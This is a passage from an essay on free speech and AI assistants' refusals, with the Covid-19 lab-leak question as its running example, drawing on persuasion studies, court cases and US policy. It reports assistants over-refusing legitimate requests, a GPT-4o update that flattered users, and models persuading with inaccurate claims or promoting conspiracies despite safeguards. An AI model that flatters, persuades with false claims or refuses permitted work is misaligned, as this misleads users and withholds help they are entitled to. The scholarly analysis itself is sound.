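Some of Bambauer's own evidence supports this reply. In one study, anaesthesiologists asked experienced doctors to review the files of patients who had suffered harm and judge whether their care had been adequate. Half the files had been secretly changed so that temporary harm became permanent, or the reverse. Despite their expertise, the reviewers were 31% less likely to judge the care appropriate when the harm was permanent, although the files were otherwise the same. Bambauer accepts that there is good reason to limit regulation where regulators have the same biases as citizens, to the same extent, and says that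 giving up the metaphor would not justify unlimited control of speech.

The research also gives a reason to hear the other side. Psychologists have tried many ways of reducing hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as inevitable. Warning people about it failed, as did relying on experts. The only method that helped was asking people how they would have explained the outcome that did not happen, which is close to what Mill wanted from a devil's advocate.

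Greg Lukianoff of FIRE, an American free speech organisation, gives up the claim that truth wins. He accepts that some bad ideas, such as the belief that the Earth is flat, survive overwhelming evidence. He values free speech mainly because it shows us what other people think, which is part of knowing what the world is like. This is a good reason not to silence people who hold such beliefs, but a weaker reason to have an assistant write essays for them, because an essay that a model produces on request does not show that anybody holds the view.

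### Attempts to test the theory

Ho and Schauer asked whether anyone could test the marketplace theory directly. They read Holmes as probably thinking that the political ideas a democracy accepts are by definition the right ones for it, which no evidence could refute. Most people who use the phrase "marketplace of ideas" today are making a factual claim, that open competition helps people find the truth. Ho and Schauer judge that existing research gives this claim "at best mixed support".

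In one line of experiments, people answered questions about an optical illusion in groups whose membership gradually changed. The researchers planted participants who gave wrong answers, then removed those participants. Plausible wrong answers influenced the group for a while, but over time new members returned to the answer that people naturally give, which was also wrong. Other studies have found that groups do better than individuals on problems with a demonstrable solution, such as mathematics problems, but are poor at using information that only some members have. That second finding is a problem for Hayek's argument, which depends on getting such information to people who can use it.

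Laboratory experiments like these are too short to settle whether open competition favours truth. Ho and Schauer give the example of a law that the Supreme Court struck down in 2012, which made it a crime to lie about having won the Medal of Honor. If such lies become common, people grow sceptical and start checking, and somebody has a reason to publish a list of genuine winners. A ban could reduce the incentive to create that list, and more of the remaining lies might then succeed. An experiment that lasted an afternoon would show that people believed the lies but would miss these slower effects.

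A fair test would also have to compare open debate with some system of restriction. Ho and Schauer first looked for a real case for this comparison and found a state that had suddenly put its campaign finance records online. They planned to check whether campaign advertisements then became more truthful, but gave up because the advertisements tended to embellish rather than lie outright, which made them hard to score.

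Ho and Schauer therefore studied other effects of restricting speech. Many American states ban campaigning near polling places, and in Manhattan and Hudson County, New Jersey, the ban extends 100 feet. Ho and Schauer mapped about 312,000 voters in Hudson County and 1.05 million in Manhattan. Whether a voter lives just inside or just outside the 100-foot line is close to random, so they compared turnout in the 2012 general election between people who lived 60 to 100 feet from a polling place and people who lived 100 to 140 feet away.

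In Hudson County, turnout dropped just inside the zone, perhaps because those voters saw fewer posters and campaigners to remind them of the election. Manhattan showed no such pattern. The Hudson County result is fragile, because one reasonable change to the statistical model removes the drop at the 100-foot line, although a dip closer to the polling place remains. Enforcement may explain why the two places differ. Election officials in New Jersey told poll workers to have residents take down campaign material inside the zone, while those in New York told them only to put up a sign. Refusal policies with similar wording could likewise have different effects, depending on how developers train their models to apply them.

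The other study concerned abortion clinics. In 2000 Massachusetts prohibited people near a clinic entrance from coming within six feet of someone without their consent to protest or offer counselling. Supporters hoped to protect access to the clinics. In the three states with such laws, the abortion rate fell by 3–4% relative to other states, though better access might have been expected to raise it. Ho and Schauer suggest that the law may have quietened aggressive protesters and made it easier for calmer opponents of abortion to persuade women.

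This finding is uncertain too. When the researchers compared Massachusetts with a weighted mix of other states, the effect appeared only if they left out Nevada. They had a reason to exclude Nevada, which had started requiring health insurers to cover contraception at about the same time, but a result that depends on excluding one state is weak evidence.

Ho and Schauer acknowledge that neither study measured whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Their work makes it hard to be confident about the effects of any restriction, even one that seems well designed. It does not show whether open debate leads to the truth more often than restricted debate.

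### Institutions that select

Some defenders of free speech think critics misunderstand how the marketplace of ideas works. Real markets depend on institutions such as courts, brands and stock exchanges, which make it easier to find out whom to trust. Blocher (2008), in *Institutions in the Marketplace of Ideas*, applies this idea from institutional economics to speech. On this reading, truth comes mostly from universities, journals and courts, which filter what they let through, rather than from an unfiltered exchange of opinions.

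Courts and scientific journals routinely refuse material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *freedom from the marketplace of speech* points out that American judges exclude expert witnesses whose methods do not meet a legal standard of reliability, and that hardly anyone thinks this threatens free speech. Goldman and Cox mention a rule of evidence that lets judges exclude even relevant material, such as when it is likely to mislead a jury. A physics journal that printed every paper it received would be less useful to physicists.

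Blocher's view answers several of the criticisms. Ordinary readers do not need to assess a virologist's data if competent reviewers have done so, and a journal's reputation helps them recognise reliable work. The censor's biases also matter less, because an institution can adopt procedures that make up for its members' failings. A trial, for example, gives each side a lawyer whose job is to find the weaknesses in the other's case.

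Institutions still make mistakes, which can take a long time to correct. Goldman and Cox cite a study suggesting that correction notices in physics journals do little to stop an error from spreading. Researchers neglected the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers for decades, even though no one censored it.

The freedom outside an institution also limits the harm its selection does. A scientist whose paper one journal rejects can send it to another or post it online, and critics can criticise the decision publicly. This is how outsiders discover that an institution has gone wrong. Blocher's argument therefore supports selection by many bodies that others can check, not by a single body that decides what everyone may read. Whether an assistant's developer resembles a journal editor is a separate question.

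### Conversations with a language model

The research on bias mostly concerned people who all received the same message. A language model can respond to each person's own reasons and keep replying for as long as they want, which might make correction more effective.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they found convincing. The treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. In the treatment group, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone who was 80% confident down to about 64%. Roughly a quarter of that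 group no longer leaned towards the theory.

The effect was still there two months later, and it appeared even among people who said the theory was important to their identity. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief in conspiracies that had really happened did not fall. In a later experiment, the same researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence, and the conversations stopped working.

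These results count against the more pessimistic readings of Bambauer's evidence. Many people who hold a false belief will change their minds if someone answers their own reasons for holding it, which a newspaper correction rarely does. But most participants still leaned towards their theory at the end. The researchers had also chosen theories to argue against and a model that argued accurately, so the experiment could not show what would happen if someone used the same model to argue for false beliefs.

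*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which about 2,700 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for the theory in some conversations and against it in others. A version without safeguards raised belief when it argued for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent the model from promoting conspiracy theories. Participants rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy.

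More encouragingly, a second conversation correcting the first undid the damage. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

This experiment partly solves a problem that Ho and Schauer thought almost insoluble. Testing whether truth itself makes a claim more persuasive requires varying how truthful a speaker is without changing the speaker, which is hard with people but takes only one line of instructions with a language model. The results suggest that truth has an advantage when both sides have to be accurate, because there is less good evidence for false theories. The advantage largely disappears if the speaker is free to make things up.

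In the largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but models that did so were less accurate. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% under this instruction. In the most persuasive set-up tested, people's views moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and around 30% of the model's claims were inaccurate.

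These models were more likely persuasive because they made many apparently factual claims than because some of those claims were false. When the researchers told a model to use deceptive information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of accurate ones, and people who cannot check twenty claims in ten minutes will still be persuaded by the false ones along with the true.

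Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments, and they may be able to produce many claims without losing accuracy, which would narrow the gap that Hackenburg and colleagues found. But the person who instructs or trains a model would still decide whether it has to be accurate, and listeners do not reliably notice when it is inaccurate.

### What follows for a developer

People who object to developers' policies of refusing to argue for false claims sometimes say that refusals are unnecessary because falsehoods lose in open debate. Critics have seriously weakened this argument. Some falsehoods survive for years in free societies, and a fluent model can make them more popular. If an assistant will write a persuasive case for any theory about any virus, better arguments may not reach the same readers.

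Even if the criticisms of the marketplace of ideas defeat one argument against refusals, they do not provide an argument for them. A developer that refuses false claims must first decide which claims are false, and its refusals will improve users' beliefs only if it decides better than users would after hearing the arguments. The criticisms give no reason to expect a company to decide better, because they apply to the company too.

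Commercial developers supply what customers want, and customers do not always want the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and explained that it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. Users had complained, so the market also helped to correct the fault, but flattery is fairly easy to notice. Customers can also tell when an assistant writes code that does not run, which gives developers a strong incentive to get code right. Developers' incentive to describe scientific controversies accurately is weak, because customers cannot tell whether an assistant has given them the wrong impression of one.

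Developers also have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to accuracy. An essay defending an unpopular theory can produce a damaging headline or annoy a government, whereas a polite refusal rarely does either. A company that follows these incentives will tend to refuse to defend disreputable claims, whether or not they are false. This is the bias towards established views that Ingber described, and it could arise without anyone at the company intending it.

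Bambauer's point about shared biases also applies to the employees who write a refusal policy and the people who rate a model's answers during training. They are as prone as anyone else to accept evidence that confirms what they already believe. Universities and courts have procedures meant to compensate for this. But if a developer declines to argue for a laboratory origin of Covid-19, users usually cannot find out what evidence it considered and have nobody to appeal to.

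## Whether an assistant that declines restricts anyone's speech

Critics of AI companies sometimes call refusals censorship. If they are right, Mill's arguments against censors apply directly to a developer whose assistant declines to argue for a laboratory origin of Covid-19. But the assistant has not stopped the user from saying anything, so the critics need a further argument to connect refusing with silencing. In its simplest form it runs:

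1. Silencing an opinion damages public knowledge.
2. An assistant that declines to express or argue for an opinion silences it.
3. So an assistant that declines to express or argue for an opinion damages public knowledge.

The first premise needs qualifying, because silencing an opinion may do little harm when many other people hold it for the same reasons. The second premise is more doubtful. Silencing an opinion usually means preventing someone who holds it from expressing it, and it is unclear who that would be when an assistant declines a request. The philosopher Étienne Brown considers the model, its developer and the user as candidates.

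### The model

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose 2025 paper Brown discusses, argue that language models cannot make assertions. On their account, a speaker can assert something only if other people can sanction that speaker for getting it wrong. A witness caught lying loses credibility, which is bad for the witness. People who find a model unreliable will trust it less, but they would do the same with a faulty thermometer. Unlike a thermometer, a model may respond to negative feedback, but Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility still isn't bad for the model. If they are right, a model that declines to argue for a laboratory origin would not have asserted anything by arguing for it, so the refusal does not silence the model.

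This argument assumes that models have no interests. Brown cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that neither experts nor the public know whether AI systems are conscious or are likely to find out soon. The legal scholar James Garvey instead argues that some AI systems qualify for free speech protection because much human speech also comes from unconscious emotion. Brown replies that people can at least reflect on what they have said and endorse or reject it, and doubts that models can. Chatbots seem to do something similar when they withdraw a claim that a user challenges, but whether this is reflection is part of the dispute.

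Even if models had opinions, training a model to refuse would also shape what it would otherwise have said, so it would be hard to identify an opinion that the refusal had silenced. A filter that blocks a finished reply would be a clearer case of silencing.

None of this makes much difference to what users learn. A thermometer asserts nothing, yet a broken one misleads everybody who reads it.

### The developer

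A developer that trains its assistant to decline has chosen not to say something, so nobody has silenced the developer either. That choice may itself count as speech under American law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the First Amendment protects the expressive choices social media platforms make when they decide which posts to display and in what order. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Brown suggests that training a model is at least as expressive. Brown's example is a chatbot trained to recommend professional help to suicidal users.

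Brown also gives a reason to doubt that a refusal is expressive. Under the test from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct is expressive only if someone intends it to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and a user who reads "I can't help with that" may not recognise one.

If developers have this right, it protects refusals, so a law that made OpenAI train ChatGPT to argue for a laboratory origin would restrict OpenAI's speech. But a right to decline does not make declining good for public knowledge.

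Some philosophers think large companies owe their users more than the law requires. Brown quotes Matthew Kramer, who argues that a company controlling a public forum has a moral duty to observe the neutrality that freedom of expression demands. Kramer was writing about social media, where removing a post separates a speaker from an audience. Most conversations with an assistant have no audience besides the user, so Kramer's argument does not obviously apply to them.

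### The user

A refusal does not stop users from typing whatever they like, but it can hinder them as speakers if they wanted to publish what the assistant would have written. How much it hinders them depends partly on whose speech the text would have been. According to Brown, the philosopher Sarah Fisher argues that people who write with a language model lack enough control over the result to be its sole authors, because they leave many detailed decisions to the model. On this view, an assistant that declines to write an essay from scratch resembles a ghostwriter who turns down a job.

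Declining to edit a user's own essay comes closer to silencing. Suppose a laboratory technician remembers a broken freezer and asks an assistant to help her describe it in a language she does not write well. She has information that no model has, and she believes what she is saying, as Mill wanted defenders of an opinion to do. If the assistant declines, her account may never reach anyone who could use it. The public loses less when an assistant declines to write a general essay from published reports, because the reports are still available. So on epistemic grounds, developers have more reason to let assistants help people express their own evidence than to let assistants write persuasive essays on demand.

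Users are also listeners. Brown quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that restricting speech that listeners want to hear requires adequate justification, even when the speaker has no constitutional rights. Sunstein relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the US government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to a colloquium. The Supreme Court let the refusal stand, but acknowledged that it affected the First Amendment rights of those who wanted to hear him. An essay published by the think tank AEI cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

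Eugene Volokh and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. They argue that a law restricting what models may say about abortion or climate change, for example, would keep users from arguments they might find persuasive and relevant to their political and moral decisions, even if the law looked neutral between viewpoints. Like Sunstein's, their argument concerns governments. A developer that declines to supply an argument does not violate anyone's constitutional right to receive it, although the user still misses the argument.

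The philosopher Rubén Marciel explains why citizens have a stake in such information. Each citizen has an interest in being well informed, so that she can advance her own political views competently, and in her fellow citizens being well informed, so that they do not support harmful or unjust policies. A refusal can therefore affect people who never use an assistant. If voters must decide how strictly to regulate virus laboratories, everyone has to live with the result, including people who never asked ChatGPT about Covid-19.

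The interest in other people's beliefs can also support refusals. Someone who fears that her neighbours will believe a well-written falsehood has reason to hope that their assistant won't write it. Brown sees a similar difficulty in Marciel's right to information, which could count for or against a given regulation depending on how it is read. Some people take it to mean that governments should leave information providers alone, while others think it obliges governments to intervene, perhaps by requiring chatbots to present contrasting views. Brown does not choose between these readings.

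### Why the model needs no rights

An epistemic justification depends on what listeners come to know, so it does not matter whether the source has rights. Mill described silencing an opinion as "robbing the human race", and thought that those who disagreed with the opinion lost even more than those who held it. The justification can apply even when there is no speaker. If an official destroyed the only records from an automatic weather station, people would know less about the weather even though no one had been silenced.

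A better version of the argument therefore leaves out silencing:

1. Public knowledge suffers when people become less likely to encounter evidence and arguments that would improve their beliefs.
2. Some refusals make users less likely to encounter such evidence and arguments.
3. So some refusals damage public knowledge.

This version avoids Butlin and Viebahn's objection because it does not require a model to assert anything. It is also weaker than the original argument, which, if sound, would give a developer a reason against every refusal to argue for an opinion. The new version applies only where users would form better beliefs with the answer than without it, and this has to be shown for each kind of request. It would not apply to a persuasive essay full of invented evidence, for example.

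### Censors and editors

A refusal might still count as censorship even if it doesn't silence a speaker in the ordinary sense. In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi adopts the philosopher J.P. Messina's definition of censorship as an attempt to suppress expressive content because it is dangerous, because it threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or because it would harm the censor's own material interests. Joshi allows that corporations can be censors, and distinguishes censorship from editing by its motive. An editor who rejects a paper for failing to meet a journal's standards is not censoring it, but one who blocks an article to placate an advertiser probably is.

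A developer could have any of these motives for declining the Covid-19 request, and the user would see the same reply whichever it was. Its staff might fear that readers will harass virologists, regard the lab-leak theory as disreputable, or want to avoid a bad headline. They might also think the case for the theory is too weak to be worth making.

One way to check whether a refusal is about quality, as an editor's might be, is to request equally weak work for the other side. A developer that cares about quality would have its assistant decline a careless argument for an animal origin too. Even so, quality is an odd reason to refuse an essay that the assistant would be writing. A journal editor receives a finished paper, but an assistant can choose the best available evidence and say that there isn't much of it.

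It is less clear that a refusal suppresses anything. A censor tries to keep content from reaching people, but a developer may only want its own product not to produce that content, like a printer who turns away a pamphlet but does not mind if another shop accepts it. On Messina's definition, the printer has not clearly attempted suppression. A developer that refused because it wanted nobody to read an argument would have attempted suppression, even if readers could easily find the argument elsewhere.

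The definition also covers refusals that almost everyone supports. A developer that declines to explain how to make a coronavirus spread more easily is trying to suppress content because it is dangerous. Calling a refusal censorship therefore does not settle whether it is wrong. Joshi accepts that censorship can be justified, but only when the censor has unusually strong evidence.

### Speaker, tool, library or adviser

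People who disagree about refusals often have different comparisons in mind. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a speaker will see nothing odd in a refusal, because a columnist may decline to defend a theory and readers have no claim to that column. The comparison works best when a user asks for a verdict, which they may take as the company's view, and badly when they ask for an argument that both sides understand to be an exercise.

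The legal scholar Tim Wu has argued that search engines and speaking machines are tools that help other people communicate. People would be outraged if a word processor would not let them type "laboratory leak". If an assistant is a tool like this, it should refuse very little, perhaps only what would help someone do serious harm. That seems right when the technician wants help with her grammar. But an assistant that writes an essay, unlike a word processor, chooses the facts and may invent some of them.

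Users who ask an assistant for arguments want something like a library. Librarians judge quality when they buy books, but a good library stocks books its staff think are wrong, and a librarian who fetches one does not endorse it. On this model, an assistant should supply a competent case for either side on request. It has less excuse than a library for leaving out a view, because shelf space doesn't limit it.

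American law is unsettled on how far readers can insist on this treatment, even from a public library. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), several Supreme Court justices thought that school officials may not remove library books simply because they dislike the ideas in them. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), a federal appeals court held that library users cannot invoke a right to receive information to challenge a removal. A private developer has more freedom than a public school or library, so the library model is better understood as a standard a developer might adopt than as a legal duty.

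A doctor or lawyer, by contrast, should sometimes decline to say what a client wants to hear. The legal scholar Robert Post develops the reasoning in *Democracy, Expertise, and Academic Freedom* (2012), which argues that expert knowledge exists only because experts constantly judge the content of one another's work. The First Amendment would protect a newspaper that claimed the moon was made of green cheese, but an astronomy department that could not deny tenure to someone who believed this would soon be useless to astronomy. The state has to treat opinions as equal in public debate, but treating them as equal within a discipline or a consulting room would destroy the knowledge that people came for. Doctors can therefore be liable for giving a patient advice that they could freely publish in a newspaper.

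Post's argument is a serious objection to the view that the pursuit of knowledge always counts against refusals. If a user asks what dose of a medicine to give a child, an assistant that treats every opinion on the internet as equally good will leave the user worse informed. The assistant should follow the experts and decline to recommend a dose they consider unsafe.

Experts have the authority to exclude an opinion because they share methods for testing it and answer to colleagues who can show that they were wrong. A developer's policy staff lack these checks on questions such as the origin of viruses, though they can rely on virologists where virologists agree. Where experts are divided, a good adviser tells the client so, and a lawyer will also write the strongest case for one side if asked. The adviser model therefore supports high standards for verdicts and medical advice, but gives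 a developer little reason to decline a one-sided essay on an open question.

### Going elsewhere

If one assistant refuses a request, the user can ask another, search the web or read a book. These alternatives are a good reason not to equate a refusal with a government ban, which aims to block all of them at once. They are a weaker reply to the epistemic argument, because that argument depends on how likely people are to encounter the evidence, and some users will not look further after a refusal.

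Competition among assistants protects users from refusals only to the extent that the assistants decline different requests. Suppose five assistants each decline a fifth of the reasonable requests on disputed topics. If they do so independently, a user who tries all five will be refused by every one in only about 3 cases in 10,000. If all five follow the same rule, that user will still be refused by every one in one case out of five.

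Most people will not try five assistants. Earlier in 2026 ChatGPT had several times the traffic of its nearest rival, so many users may well not ask another assistant after it refuses. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research group, notes that companies are rapidly adding generative AI to social media, email, word processors and search engines. An employee whose company buys one of these products may not have chosen the model in it, and a user who leaves a chatbot for a search engine may get an answer from another model. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of the same group told the journalist Green that heavy restrictions on a chatbot's answers reduce the diversity of perspectives available to users.

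The objection is strongest when the assistant tells users that it is refusing. Someone who asks a general question about the pandemic and gets an answer that omits the laboratory theory has no reason to look for it elsewhere. A developer that relies on competitors to supply what its assistant withholds should at least make sure users notice the refusal.

### Pressure from governments

A government can make assistants more alike than they would be under competition, because officials who influence every developer at once can impose the same refusal on all five assistants in the example. Those officials may also have their own reasons to discourage certain answers. A developer that decides alone can have bad motives too, but its competitors do not have to copy its refusals.

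President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) told US agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races.

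Read literally, neither principle gives an assistant a reason to decline the Covid-19 request. The essay's slant comes from the user's own prompt, and an assistant that gave a verdict instead would have to admit that the evidence is uncertain. But the order is not neutral about which ideas count as ideology. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of a dogma and places unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading. A developer eager to keep its contracts might train a model to avoid these subjects, even though researchers still debate how common unconscious bias is and how much it affects behaviour.

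The order applies only to what the government buys, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Like any customer, the government may decide what to pay for. Still, if a developer finds it cheaper to train one model than two, the government's preferences will also affect what the public can get.

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The office's version of the neutrality principle drops the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and they must give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They may also ask which outputs a vendor's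 filters restrict and whether the vendor has modified its model to comply with a foreign government's rules. The instructions lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

Agencies were still implementing the order in autumn 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued contract terms for AI on October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and they took effect on October 19. An earlier draft required contractors to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" under the two principles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Later in October, the Pentagon sent its own guidance to its purchasing officials (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

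The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has proposed going further, with a policy that covers products sold to anyone. In its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, the FTC argues that a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts a model's output to serve ideological objectives it has not disclosed. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) quotes the example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question in order to correct "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, if the disclosure was prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect.

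The proposal does not specifically address refusals, but it could cover some. If a company advertised an objective assistant and secretly trained it to argue for only one side of the dispute about Covid-19, customers could reasonably feel misled. Disclosure would help them, because they would know to look elsewhere for the other side.

Without disclosure, the FTC would have to decide whether an answer was distorted, which requires a view of what an accurate answer is. On the origin of Covid-19, a consumer protection agency would have to take a position on a question that has divided intelligence agencies. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by a digital rights group, objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, points out that the FTC has long policed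 commercial speech such as advertising, which has less constitutional protection than other speech. It complains that the draft does not explain how the First Amendment could allow the agency to police a model's answers in the same way. CyberScoop reports that opposition has come from across the political spectrum and that the draft does not fully explain how the FTC would determine that a system is biased.

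The FTC, in turn, claims that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives. It argues that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict. Each government could sincerely believe it was protecting accuracy from the other.

The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. The law firm BCLP describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The FTC's statement could still influence developers, because a company that fears an investigation may change its model before anyone orders it to. Foreign governments may have a similar influence, since *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that models more often refuse to criticise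 governments that punish criticism.

It makes no immediate difference to the user whether a company or a government decided that an assistant should leave out an argument, but it matters more over time. A company can drop its own rule when users complain, and until then a competitor can offer what it declines. A government can keep a mistaken rule in place for every company at once, and users would then have no other assistant to show them what they were missing.

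## Refusing because a claim is thought false

Suppose a developer has its assistant decline to argue that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The developer's staff believe the virus came from animals, and their only aim is to keep users from believing something false. This is one of the best motives for censorship, but Joshi argues that it almost never justifies censoring one side of a public or scientific controversy, even when the censor has good evidence and is right.

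Joshi considers the case most favorable to censorship, in which the censor reasons well and has no biases, while members of the public may reason badly. But the censor can still make mistakes and has only the evidence available at the time. If even this censor would rarely be justified, real censors have weaker grounds for censorship.

### Why knowledge is not enough

Even weak evidence against a true belief is worth having. In one of Joshi's examples, a coin lands heads in nine of ten tosses, and an observer concludes that it is biased. The eleventh toss is tails. The observer should still think the coin is biased, but with less confidence. If the coin was either fair or weighted to land heads 90% of the time, and the two were equally likely at the start, the observer's confidence that it is weighted should drop from about 98% to 89%. Hiding the eleventh toss would leave the observer too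 confident in a belief that may well be true.

Knowing that a claim is true does not make it safe to block evidence against it, because new evidence can destroy knowledge. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made this point in 1973, and it answers a censor who might argue that evidence against a truth must be misleading, so anyone who knows that the virus came from animals can safely block evidence that it did not. If I know that my car is in the car park and a colleague mentions that a tow truck has been round, I may no longer know it, and then I cannot dismiss what she said as misleading. In Joshi's example, knowing that I have arranged to meet a friend at a restaurant is a good reason to drive there, but not to ignore text messages on the way.

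Joshi explains this by saying that people can only act on what they think they know, and they are sometimes wrong about that. He reads Mill's charge of infallibility the same way. Someone who was never mistaken about what she knew could safely ignore contrary evidence. Anyone else who blocks such evidence does something only infallibility would justify, even if she feels modest about her beliefs. So a developer cannot answer Mill's charge just by admitting that it might be wrong.

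There may be exceptions. *Stealing Harman's Thought* (2018) describes a packet from Miss Lead, who is notorious for deceiving people with truths. You know that unless its pages are blank, reading them will change your mind and convince you that you were wrong to suspect her. The article concludes that you should leave the packet closed. That seems defensible, but it depends on knowing beforehand that a particular source misleads. A developer might know this about a tobacco company's leaflet, but it cannot know this about everything people will write about a virus.

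### Narrow and wide censorship

Joshi distinguishes blocking a single bad inference from blocking a whole side of a question. Suppose Arthi wants to publicise a fact that she wrongly thinks is evidence against some true claim. Boris would believe her, and others would then believe Boris. Catherine sees the mistake and stops Arthi from arguing this. Joshi calls this narrow censorship. An assistant would do something similar if it freely discussed the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory but declined to argue that an outbreak in Wuhan is enough to prove it.

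Even Catherine needs to be right that Arthi's fact is irrelevant to the claim, that plenty of people are as gullible as Boris, and that few are like David, who would see through Arthi's inference but learn something else from the fact. A reader who rejects the argument about Wuhan may still learn from it that scientists keep bat viruses in a large city, which matters for how governments should regulate laboratories. David may also have information that Catherine lacks, which might make the fact good evidence for the claim after all.

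Wide censorship discourages people from offering any evidence against a claim. A policy of never arguing that a virus came from a laboratory is an example. To justify it, the censor needs good grounds for thinking that no discovery would make much difference to whether the claim is credible.

Refusing because a claim is thought false requires predicting the results of other people's research. Joshi cites Philip Tetlock's findings on forecasting, that even experts struggle to predict complex social and political systems and that better forecasters are more open-minded. The evidence that emerges about a virus's origin depends on which records governments release, which projects get funding and who decides to talk. Neither virologists nor software companies have special skill at predicting these things.

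### Lewis's inquisitor

The philosopher David Lewis imagined an inquisitor who takes Mill seriously. The inquisitor first debates the heretics with an open mind. If they fail to persuade him, he considers himself entitled to act on his opinion and "burns his former partners in discussion at the stake". He has apparently done everything Mill asked. A developer could similarly consult experts on both sides for a year before training its assistant to refuse.

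Nishi Shah replies on Mill's behalf that being justified in a belief includes being disposed to reconsider it, and that the inquisitor shows he lacks this disposition by lighting the fire. Joshi replies without relying on that view of justification. He grants that the inquisitor may be justified on the day he finishes debating. But over the years, people may find contrary evidence and keep quiet about it, and others will not look for evidence they could never publish. The remaining evidence is therefore an unrepresentative sample. If censors had banned criticism of Newton's physics in 1859, Joshi argues, people today would have less reason to believe it than people had then, because they could not tell whether the ban had suppressed something like Einstein's theory.

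Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each of 100 claims, and 95 of them are true. Over the next five years, open discussion would produce strong evidence against three of the five false claims, and strong but misleading evidence against five of the true ones. That leaves 92 surviving claims, of which 90 are true, so people can be about 98% confident in each. If nobody may challenge the claims, all 100 survive and people lose this gain, because the right level of confidence is still 95%.

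On these figures Joshi's conclusion is slightly too strong. The censor's confidence can't rise over time, but it doesn't have to fall, and three errors go uncorrected. Only people who did not know about the ban should become less confident. They will have assumed that the claims had withstood five years of scrutiny, so when they learn that nobody could object, their confidence should drop from 98% back to 95%. Joshi's *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* similarly argues that social pressure not to share evidence is a reason to suspect that the evidence we have is lopsided.

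In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, the philosopher Neil Levy disagrees with Joshi on a related matter and disputes the claim that people lose their warrant for a belief unless experts are seen to answer even poor objections to it. Levy seems right. Biologists ignore most creationist pamphlets, and our reasons for believing in evolution are no weaker for it. But an ignored pamphlet stays in circulation, where someone can notice if it contains a good point.

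The censor can also appeal to the same arithmetic, because the ban spares the public five misleading cases against true claims, though it also blocks three corrections. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how badly people handle misleading evidence.

### Facebook's rule on the origin of Covid-19

In February 2021, Facebook announced that it would remove the claim that Covid-19 is "man-made or manufactured", one version of the laboratory theory. The announcement appeared in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a running post by the company's head of integrity. Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization and other health bodies, and it listed the claim as "debunked" alongside the claim that vaccines cause autism. Groups and accounts that repeatedly shared such claims could be removed from the site.

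The rule lasted 107 days. On May 26 Facebook announced it would stop removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations" and further advice from public health experts. It announced no change to the rules on vaccines.

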